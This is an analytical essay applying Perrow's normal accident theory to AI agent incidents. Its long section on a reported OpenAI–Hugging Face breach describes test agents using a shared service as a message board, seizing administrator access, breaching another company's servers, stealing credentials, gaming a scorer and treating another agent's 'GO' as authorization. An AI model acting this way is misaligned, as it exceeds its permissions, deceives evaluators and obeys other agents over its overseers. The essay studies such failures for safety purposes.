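Like Perrow's crane operator, Yue could see exactly what was happening but couldn't prevent it. She had tried the agent on unimportant emails first, which is more care than many users take. The case looks mainly like a failure of control in a tightly coupled deployment. Because the harm was confined to one mailbox, Perrow might also call it an incident rather than an accident.

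### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious of the four cases occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in isolated environments and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents responsible used an unreleased research model, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

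The trouble had started about two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent whose task required a missing file left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, others found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without authorization.

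On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and made it unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the evaluations on July 7. By July 8, agents had created a new message board and were back on the internet.

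Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. noze also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' logs need careful checking.

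OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but it concerned their activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The alert came eight days after the attack began and more than seven weeks after the internal team's first observations.

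The agents may have acted quickly once they reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had weeks to prevent the attack. Coupling was therefore fairly loose for most of this period, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the agents moved too fast for people to respond. Several groups of people each saw part of the problem, but none understood it well enough to stop it.

#### What OpenAI and its critics emphasize

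OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the tasks were apparently impossible, the models persisted with them for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. This account closely resembles a description of a system accident.

OpenAI also accepts some of the blame in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says only that they "could have". Those leading the response on July 5 did not know how significant the message board was, although an internal team had seen it in use in May and responders had traced it in June.

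OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It used this software for many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time might not have done as well, because the company has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

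Critics focus on organizational failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

The outside investigation was too limited to establish how serious the failures were. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Redwood Research's web version lists a wider period beginning on June 26, which still omits the warning signs in May, so the public account of those signs comes mainly from OpenAI. METR thinks a full investigation of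 an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

#### How the failures combined

The case for an interaction between unsolvable tasks and the message board is strong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. An agent stuck on a task it could not solve would have done less harm without a way to recruit others, and the board would have mattered less if the agents had been able to finish their work.

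Some agents misunderstood the scoring, which made things worse. Many agents had already found a way to get the answer by cheating. But some had read ExploitGym's public rules, which also required agents to use the intended security flaw, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to meet that requirement. OpenAI's version didn't check for it, so the extra work gained them nothing. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the effort to deceive the scorer went on for days.

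Agents also influenced one another directly. In one exchange, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although no person had approved anything. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

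OpenAI did not intend to give agents impossible tasks or expect them to create a message board. By the end of June, however, responders knew that agents were using the board and getting around their access limits. Although the attack on another company was still a surprise, responders already knew that the agents could cooperate and leave their assigned environment.

The situation was also hard to interpret. The responders in June were looking at a hacking test, where suspicious activity is normal, so the warning may have seemed less alarming. By the standard Perrow applied to Chernobyl, the breach still involved negligence, because OpenAI had seen serious warning signs, was not using a monitor it had, and restarted the evaluations before the right people understood what had gone wrong. Like the PocketOS incident, this was a system accident by the 1984 definition, but careful people could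 have prevented it.

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should expect such incidents as technology becomes more complicated, and even welcome them as a chance to prepare. It compares the breach to the Morris Worm of 1988, a graduate student's program meant to measure the size of the early internet that spread out of control because of a bug. The worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

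The comparison is useful for thinking about how institutions learn, because the worm led to a permanent team for responding to computer emergencies. But the worm is not a good example of a system accident. In the essay's account, a single bug caused most of the damage and the links between computers spread it, whereas at OpenAI several different failures had to combine.

### Whether purposeful behaviour is a failure

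Perrow's accidents begin when a part fails, such as a valve that sticks or a procedure that is wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued high scores with considerable skill and did not break down in this way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A theory about failures may therefore seem an odd way to explain the breach.

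But a part can also fail without breaking down, by competently doing something its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tested the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The failure was in what the model had learned, and because hundreds of agents used the same model, it was also a common-cause failure.

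Even under this broader definition, a purposeful agent differs from a faulty valve because it can search for another fault to combine with its own. The PocketOS agent did this, and the token it found might otherwise have sat harmlessly in a file for years. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents searched for weaknesses and shared what they found.

Perrow thinks serious system accidents are rare because many conditions have to combine in just the right way. That reasoning is weaker when an agent is searching for such a combination. The chance of a dangerous combination then depends on how capable the agent is and how long it searches, as well as on how often separate parts happen to fail at the same time. For Hugging Face the incident was an attack, and it was an accident only from OpenAI's side, because nobody there had intended it.

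An agent's behaviour is also easier to anticipate when it serves a purpose. A reader commenting on an investigator's essay from Planned Obsolescence suggests that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. If so, designers can expect an agent with an impossible task to try whatever its permissions allow, even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. The general danger is more obvious since the breach, so a company that repeats OpenAI's arrangement would have a weaker claim that nobody anticipated the result.

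Perrow's theory therefore better explains why people at OpenAI failed to understand the warnings than why the agents kept going. The agents' training and the tasks they were given better explain their persistence.

### The verdicts and the missing cases

None of the four incidents passes every question.

| Incident | Failures interacted? | Unanticipated? | Hard to understand at the time? | No serious negligence? | Verdict |
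|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | The combination, probably | Only the state of the backups | Doubtful | System accident, but preventable |
| AWS, December 2025 | Barely | No | No sign of it | Doubtful | Component failure accident, on limited evidence |
| Meta mail agent | Probably | Uncertain | No | Yes | Probably component failures |
| Hugging Face | Yes | At first, then only in part | Yes | No | System accident, but preventable |

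Two of these four accidents were system accidents, but the proportion among all agent accidents may differ because these four became public for unusual reasons. Crane wrote a dramatic post that included a machine's apparent confession. Unnamed sources told a newspaper about the AWS disruption two months after it happened. Yue's job was to make AI safer, which made the story of her inbox especially appealing. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own reasons to disclose the breach.

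Incidents can receive very different amounts of attention. When a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume on April 13, the only public result was a short thread on a support forum. A count based on news reports would have included only the other case.

News coverage could also make system accidents look more or less common than they are. Journalists may prefer complicated failures to ordinary ones, such as an agent deleting the wrong file from a single folder. But a system accident can be so confusing that the people involved never work out what happened and record it as an unexplained bug.

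Perrow also points out that after an accident, investigators find conditions A and B and blame them, but nobody checks the plants that had the same two conditions and no accident. A third condition may have made the difference. Many companies probably keep powerful tokens in files that their agents can read, and most have presumably not lost a database. Without records from those companies, no one can tell how dangerous this practice usually is, or what else had to go wrong at PocketOS.

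## Whether severe accidents remain likely as errors become rarer

Four incidents cannot show how often failures in an agent deployment will combine. The two system accidents among them were also preventable, so a careful company with a better agent might hope to escape such accidents altogether. The case against that hope rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Wider permissions add ways for the systems in a deployment to affect one another.
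2. Nobody can foresee all the harmful interactions that result.
3. Where coupling is tight, some of these interactions will spread before people can stop them.
4. Making individual errors rarer does not remove the interactions.
5. Agents carry out so many tasks that even a very unlikely accident will probably happen eventually.

The conclusion is that severe accidents remain likely even as agents make fewer mistakes. Each premise is easy to accept in a weak form, for example that some harmful interactions will come as a surprise. But the weak forms could all be true even if severe accidents happened only once a century. The conclusion follows only if harmful interactions are common enough, and spread often enough, to outweigh the improvement in the agents.

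### Earlier versions of the argument

Before agents came into wide use, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They argue that people understand a system less well as its AI components become more complex and take on a broader role, and that normal accidents increase as a result. They also found malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. Published failures are a poor sample of all failures, but these give no reason to worry only about attacks.

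In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argued that a normal accident in AI was only a matter of time. They conceded that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They also expected no deaths soon, because AI systems could not take on tasks outside their design. Both points are weaker now that agents choose their own steps. The essay's historical evidence is less convincing, because it presents Chernobyl as having unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, whereas Perrow concluded that Chernobyl was not a system accident.

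In a 2026 column for Mint, India's chief economic adviser made the case against agents, arguing that they can interact in effectively infinite ways, so nobody can list their possible failures in advance. The column drew on the two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues examine the companies that build AI. They argue that organizations come to treat each uneventful deployment as proof of safety, and can drift towards disaster while following all their own safety procedures. They chose three famous disasters to illustrate this drift, and acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

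### When extra permissions matter

An agent with access to 20 systems could combine them in 190 pairs, but a pair has no effect until a task uses both systems. A task that uses three systems involves only three pairs. The other permissions add no risk to that task as long as the agent doesn't use them.

The PocketOS agent searched for another token only after encountering a credential mismatch. If that is typical, unneeded permissions add most of their risk when something has already gone wrong, which is also when a second failure can do the most harm. A company that monitored only successful tasks would underestimate this risk.

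Wider access can also remove interactions. Suppose a shop's employees retype every order from the website into the accounts, and their typing errors cause puzzling discrepancies weeks later. An agent that can use both systems might prevent those discrepancies. Williams and Yampolskiy assert that a broader role for AI makes a system harder to understand, but they do not measure this effect, which probably depends on what the AI replaces.

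Perrow partly supports the optimists. In *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that many systems were at first both complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them later became more linear or more loosely coupled. He adds that risky systems have still grown in number and scale. The first premise is therefore strongest for permissions that an agent does not need, and much weaker for those that replace a clumsy arrangement between people.

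### Surprises and limits on damage

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, draws on Perrow to explain why accidents take people by surprise. If designers had foreseen a harmful behaviour, they would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it, so most of the accidents that still happen are ones nobody foresaw. This is only partly true of agents, since Railway had documented some of the weaknesses behind the PocketOS deletion but had not removed them.

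The Mint column overstates how surprising agents' failures have been. It claims that nobody predicted those in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, but in several of them agents obeyed strangers or believed impostors, which are familiar problems. An infinite number of possible interactions also does not imply a large number of harmful ones.

The adviser wants companies to test agents at length, with people trying to break them, before using them widely where mistakes would be serious. This testing would probably uncover many dangerous interactions. But if nobody can list the possible failures, testing can't show that none remain, and the column doesn't explain how a company would know when it had tested enough.

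A company can also limit harm without foreseeing its cause, so surprises are most dangerous where nobody has set a limit. If a shop's payment system caps refunds at $500 a day, the shop cannot lose more than that in refunds, whether the cause is a misread email, a duplicated order or something nobody has thought of. Limits work well for money, which is easy to count, but less well for harms that are hard to define in advance. A refund limit would not have kept the medicine customer's address off the shop's website.

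### Attention when errors are rare

Whether a surprise turns into an accident depends partly on how quickly people respond. Williams and Yampolskiy list four influences on this: the delay before an AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention people pay, and whether they can correct the problem. In the earlier test for tight coupling, the delay is *s*, visibility and attention largely determine *d*, and the ability to correct the problem largely determines *r*.

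All four can change as agents improve, and not always for the better. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that as a system becomes more automated, people pay less attention to it and understand it less well. An employee who used to find a mistake in an agent's work every day may stop looking once mistakes turn up only once a year. If an agent's errors became ten times rarer, but the share that spread before anyone noticed rose from 5 percent to 50 percent, the same number of errors would spread as before.

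However, companies can choose how tightly to couple their agents' actions. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for the user, and systems can hold deletions for a while without slowing the agent. The third premise then applies mainly to actions that nobody can usefully delay and those that nobody has thought to delay. The deletion of PocketOS's volume was in the second group, since Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard and needed only to do the same for its API.

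### Fewer errors and more connections

The fourth premise is the most open to calculation. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, describes the risk from a group of agents as the sum of each agent's own risk, a term for each pair of agents that interact, and further terms for larger groups. The same sum could describe the systems that a single agent uses. A better agent reduces the risk in each system, but its effect on the pair terms depends on how many pairs there are and why their errors coincide.

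In an invented example, an agent's chance *p* of making an error in any one system during a task falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The number of connected systems rises from 5 to 20, so the number of pairs rises from 10 to 190. Each pair in which both systems have an error counts as one double failure.

If the errors are independent, the chance of an error in both systems of a pair is *p*². This chance falls by a factor of 100, while the number of pairs rises by a factor of 19, so the expected number of double failures falls to 19% of its former level.

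Errors may also have a shared cause. For example, an agent that confuses two customers with the same name may enter the wrong person in every system it updates. If the chance of an error in each system is *p*, and a fraction β of errors have a shared cause, the chance of an error in both of two systems is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide.

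| Expected double failures per million tasks | 5 systems, 1% errors | 20 systems, 0.1% errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 1,000 | 190 | 0.19 times |
| A tenth of errors share a cause | 10,810 | 19,154 | 1.77 times |

With shared causes, double failures increase even though the agent has become ten times more reliable, because β*p* falls only tenfold, as *p* does, while there are 19 times as many pairs. If slightly less than 1 percent of errors had a shared cause, the extra connections would exactly cancel the improvement, and any larger share would make double failures more common.

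However, the table counts pairs of failed systems, not the occasions on which something goes wrong. In the simplest version of this model, a shared cause makes every connected system fail at once, so a single event with 20 systems counts as 190 pairs. Occasions on which at least two systems fail together fall from about 1,800 to about 250 per million tasks, but each shared cause affects 20 systems instead of 5.

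Whether accidents rise or fall depends on how many of the pairs are dangerous. If one pair in a thousand can cause harm when both systems fail, accidents rise from about 11 to about 17 per million tasks, because a failure across 20 systems is much more likely to include a dangerous pair than a failure across five. If one pair in ten can cause harm, most shared failures already caused harm with five systems. Accidents then fall from about 730 to about 115 per million tasks, but those with a shared cause are likely to do more damage. The second result is the closest in this calculation to the pattern that worries Perrow's followers, in which accidents become rarer and more severe.

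The calculation also assumes that each task involves every connected system, which overstates the effect of extra permissions. β could also change. It would probably rise if a company gave one agent a single token for every system, and fall if it used separate credentials for each. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same errors, but this differs from the share of one agent's errors that affect several systems.

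A shared cause does not always mean a system accident either. Copying the wrong customer's name into 20 systems could be severe, but it would be a component failure accident, like the currency mistake described earlier. The calculation therefore gives more support to the claim that severe accidents may persist than to Perrow's explanation of them.

### Accidents without an error

Some accidents involve no error that a better agent would avoid. In EAIR's payments test, each payment was within the agent's own limit, but the payments together broke the company's rule.

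Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older example, which engineers called "bursting", from the control systems they developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Unlike a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, an adaptive controller keeps adjusting its rule to suit the equipment it controls, using the signals it receives. When the equipment ran smoothly for a long time, the signals varied too little for the controller to learn from, and its settings gradually drifted until it suddenly began to swing back and forth. The swings supplied the varied signals it needed to correct itself and become stable again.

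The long quiet period caused the trouble, and no part of the controller had broken. Designers could not have predicted the problem by testing the controller alone, because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment. The case is good evidence that a reliable part can behave badly once people connect it to something else. Engineers eventually explained the behaviour and found ways to reduce it, though some of those remedies were more complex controllers, which brought problems of their own.

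### How much "inevitable" means

Even a low accident rate produces many accidents if agents carry out enough tasks. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a model with the same error rate as a person makes more errors in the same time because it works faster. In the calculation with independent errors, double failures fell to about a fifth, but companies would cancel that gain by running a little over five times as many tasks.

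Agent use is growing. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The number of accidents can fall even as activity grows, if people keep working to lower the accident rate. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow acknowledges that flying had become safer but predicts that the expansion of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". Airlines now carry far more passengers than they did then, with fewer fatal accidents.

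Calling severe accidents "inevitable" can hide how much the accident rate matters. Suppose each task has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a severe accident. The chance of at least one accident in a million tasks is then 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With any constant chance above zero, an accident becomes nearly certain if the tasks continue for long enough. The table shows how differently "inevitable" accidents can affect a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day.

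| Chance of a severe accident per task | Chance of at least one in a million tasks | Average wait at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost certain | 10 days |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 2.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 2,700 years |

The accident is inevitable in every row, but few companies would worry about the one in the last row. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a paper in which Shrivastava and colleagues make this objection to Perrow. The paper notes that some systems will be out of service long before their inevitable accident is due, so that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

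The objection is stronger for one company than for society. If a thousand companies each ran 1,000 tasks a day, an accident that occurs once in a million tasks would happen to each company every 2.7 years on average, but somewhere among them about once a day. Regulators and suppliers of widely used models therefore have reason to worry about accidents that an individual customer could sensibly ignore.

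Tasks are not really independent, however. If a flaw in a popular model affected a thousand tasks at a time, a million tasks would amount to only a thousand separate chances of an accident. With a one-in-a-million probability for each, the chance of any accident would be about 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent if the tasks were independent. However, an accident would involve a thousand tasks at once. The average number of failed tasks would be the same in both cases, but when failures are spread out, people have a chance to learn from the first one before others occur.

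### Whether companies widen permissions as agents improve

The calculation assumed that the number of connected systems quadruples as errors fall. If companies kept agents' permissions the same, more reliable agents would cause fewer accidents. The argument therefore depends on whether people give agents broader permissions as the agents become more reliable.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, described earlier, found that experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as new users. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust. It also notes that some users may just be changing a setting they never liked, since the program asks for approval of every action by default.

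The longest stretches of independent work have grown too. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, the 99.9th-percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements among the likely reasons.

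Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much independence models could handle and how much people give them. In Perrow's terms, some of this gap is slack, though a company may see it as wasted ability. People could use up that slack by giving models more independence, even if the models don't improve.

These findings concern approval more than permissions. A user who stops approving each command removes a chance to catch a mistake, which tightens the coupling, but doesn't give the agent access to any new system. Stein's figures on agent tools come closer to measuring permissions, and they show a large rise in the share of tools that can change things. However, they can't show whether any particular company gave its agent more access because the agent had proved reliable. There is fairly good evidence that people supervise agents less as they gain experience,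 but still little evidence that they widen permissions for the same reason.

A history without accidents is also a weaker reason for trust than it seems. Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with NASA before the loss of the *Challenger*. On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that it was unsafe.

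Anthropic's most experienced users had completed about 750 sessions. If one of them had never had a serious accident, and every session carried the same risk, the user could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such accidents happen less than about once in 250 sessions. That record would be even weaker evidence about the risk after the user connected the agent to another ten systems.

Companies can trust an agent more without giving it wider permissions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a design decision instead of something that inevitably follows from its abilities. A company could use a much better agent for the same narrow job and keep all the safety gained from fewer errors. Some companies have also become stricter after an accident, as Amazon did after the disruption involving Kiro.

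But those who decide on permissions don't always bear the consequences. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk". He describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving its premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders and cut the number of inspectors, and those who remained signed up properties that were too dangerous. Its currency profits more than covered the extra losses, but the public faced more fires and explosions. A company that gives its agent broad permissions to save an hour of an administrator's time may likewise leave others with most of the risk, as happened to people collecting rental cars when PocketOS lost its database.

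### Small blackouts and large ones

Power grids are the best-known case in which preventing small failures might make large ones worse. When a transmission line fails, electricity shifts to other lines. If those are already close to their limits, they may fail too, and the blackout spreads. The blackout of August 2003 in the United States contributed to 90 deaths and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016).

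Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, studied the whole record of North American blackouts rather than the details of particular ones. The frequency of large blackouts appeared to follow a power law. Under a power law, larger events are rarer, but very large ones are much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. One would expect this pattern if the grid operated near a critical point, where a small disturbance can set off a failure of almost any size.

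Their explanation is that the grid drifts towards that point. Demand rises and companies try to get more out of the lines they have, which reduces spare capacity. Blackouts lead engineers to strengthen the grid, which increases spare capacity. Over many years the two pressures roughly balance. Physicists call such a process self-organized criticality, and their standard illustration is a pile of sand that grows steeper as grains fall on it until one causes a slide.

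If this is right, preventing small blackouts can make large ones more likely. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), a survey of communication over power lines, quotes a warning from this research that some methods of suppressing small blackouts could eventually have this effect. This could happen, for example, if companies take the quiet years as a sign that they can run the lines closer to their limits. A University of Alaska Fairbanks page, *The Dynamics of Blackouts in Power Transmission Systems and other Infrastructure Systems*, lists four of the group's papers on such measures and describes the results as often counterintuitive.

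The record is at least consistent with the warning. The same survey quotes a finding by Hines and colleagues that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This doesn't show that the efforts made matters worse, because demand grew over the same period and there might have been more large blackouts without the efforts.

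Other researchers dispute the explanation. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen analysed 19 years of North American blackouts and concluded that the data cast doubt on self-organized criticality, and the sandpile in particular, as a model of the grid. Some newer simulations produce no power law, and their blackouts either stay very small or spread across a large part of the system. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) tried to reconcile this pattern with the power law by varying how much overload a line can tolerate and how overloaded lines fail.

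The disagreement affects whether counting minor accidents can help estimate the risk of severe ones. Under a power law, medium-sized failures are a useful guide to how often large ones will happen. If failures are either tiny or enormous, even many tiny ones may be little help in estimating the risk of an enormous one. Nobody has enough data on agent accidents to tell which pattern, if either, they follow.

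The comparison with agents holds best for the slow part of the process. Users who stop requiring approval for actions after months without trouble resemble a power company that runs its lines harder after quiet years. In both cases, a good safety record leads people to reduce the margin that helped produce it. The comparison is much weaker for the way failures spread. When a power line fails, physics determines which other lines take its load, but an agent's mistake in a calendar doesn't force extra work onto the payment system. Retries can have a similar effect, as they did in the AWS outage, but companies can limit retries far more easily than they can control how load shifts across a grid.

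The grid research also does not imply that preventing small failures is pointless. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* examined maintenance strategies that might suppress large blackouts by keeping the grid away from its critical point. The equivalent for agents would be to leave permissions and supervision unchanged when errors fall. Fixing small errors becomes dangerous mainly when people respond to the added safety by broadening permissions or reducing supervision.

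### Accidents that could have been much worse

The argument's conclusion concerns severe accidents, but most accidents are not severe. For example, companies reported nearly 500 toxic-gas mishaps at US chemical plants in the year to July 31, 1985, which caused 30 injuries and no deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). In one week of January, ten plants had leaks, and one leak was three times as big as the West Virginia release that later sent 135 people to hospitals.

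Over 20 years, the United States had 17 chemical releases that could have been as deadly as Bhopal. They were a tiny fraction of all such releases, and none became a comparable catastrophe. *Accidents, Normal* gives estimates of 4,000 to 10,000 deaths at Bhopal. Perrow explains the contrast with examples of good luck elsewhere. A vapour cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb formed at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The 1974 explosion that wrecked a chemical plant at Flixborough in England happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were out shopping. Warning also saves lives. The Vaiont dam in Italy failed without warning and 3,000 people died, whereas a few hours' notice before the Grand Teton dam failed in the United States kept the deaths to a few.

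The 17 dangerous releases that passed without catastrophe show that such a release need not become one, but they leave a lot of doubt about how small the chance was. If each release had had a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance that none of the 17 did.

"Severe" also includes accidents far less harmful than Bhopal. The Hugging Face breach counts as severe because it harmed a company outside the deployment. None of the four recorded incidents killed anyone. The claim that severe accidents will continue is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that agents will cause a catastrophe.

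Luck also plays a part in agents' accidents. In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway had offsite backups. A company that keeps several copies of a database can restore it, but no one can restore a town from a copy after a chemical plant accident. But distance offers little protection when a credential works from anywhere, and luck offers less protection when agents search for what they need, as they did at PocketOS and OpenAI.

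## Whether backups, monitors and approvals make accidents less likely

PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept backups that the agent's request did not delete. Companies could add more safeguards of this sort, such as copies of the data, software that monitors the agent, or an employee who approves its actions, but Perrow argues that every safeguard is also another part that can fail and can interact with other parts in ways nobody planned. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky similarly criticized nuclear regulators for adding safety devices wherever they could, arguing that each device interacts with the rest of the plant and sometimes creates a new danger.

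### A safety device that caused a meltdown

A device meant to make a meltdown less dangerous caused the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor in October 1966. According to UCS, somebody worried late in the design that fuel from a melting core would collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the nuclear reaction there. The designers added cone-shaped metal guides to spread the molten fuel out, and covered them with six thin liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point. Two of the liners came loose. The liquid sodium used as coolant carried them up to the core, where they blocked its flow, and two fuel elements partly melted.

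Sensors had shown a problem months earlier. In June the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the sodium leaving the others, and by August it was 40 to 47 percent hotter. Workers suspected that the sensors were faulty and moved four fuel elements to check. They restarted the reactor in October and shut it down only after radiation alarms went off. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi*, there was no abnormal release of radiation, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later. By then workers had removed the guides because they had decided that the guides served no useful safety purpose.

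Fermi shows that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards usually do more harm than good. Perrow himself classifies Fermi as a component failure accident, and UCS argues that reviewers could have prevented it by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson find Perrow's case against redundancy compelling but object that he overlooks other ways to make systems safer, many of which also make them simpler.

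Safeguards for agents can cause accidents in the same way. A program that restores a database from a backup must have permission to overwrite it, so if the program runs by mistake, it can erase a week of new orders. In the AWS outage, automatic safeguards kept removing capacity until engineers switched them off.

### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. He thought that backups could all fail from the same cause, that people might rely on one another to do the checking, and that backups might encourage them to take greater risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his argument.

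Sagan illustrates common-cause failure with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. If each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and any one engine can keep the aircraft in the air, an aircraft with one engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. A second engine lowers this to about 0.8 in 1,000, but a third raises it to 1.2 in 1,000, which is worse than having one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give the 777 two engines.

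A monitor that can suspend any account in a company resembles the third engine. If it mistakes a routine update for an attack, it could shut down every system at once. A monitor that can pause only the agent it watches is much less dangerous.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. It distinguishes cascades, in which one part's failure causes another's, from failures with a common external cause. These need different remedies. A barrier between two engines might stop a fire from spreading, but separating two AI models won't help if both have already learned the same mistake.

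People, unlike engines, know when somebody else is also checking, and they may check less carefully as a result. An employee might approve an agent's request, assuming the monitoring software would have caught anything dangerous. The people who run the software might tolerate its gaps because an employee has to approve every request. Agents can show a similar pattern. In Xie and colleagues' test, models rarely installed a harmful skill unless a review skill had endorsed it first.

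The damage depends on how much less careful people become. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop about 84 percent of attacks, but six guards stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption, so that each additional guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. The guards' combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that.

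No public data showed which model was closer to the truth. Bunn concluded that Sagan had given a good reason to think carefully about extra guards but had not shown that they were a mistake. He also pointed out that a larger force can require two people for dangerous work, which a small one may not be able to do. He recommended measuring the effects in exercises with mock attackers.

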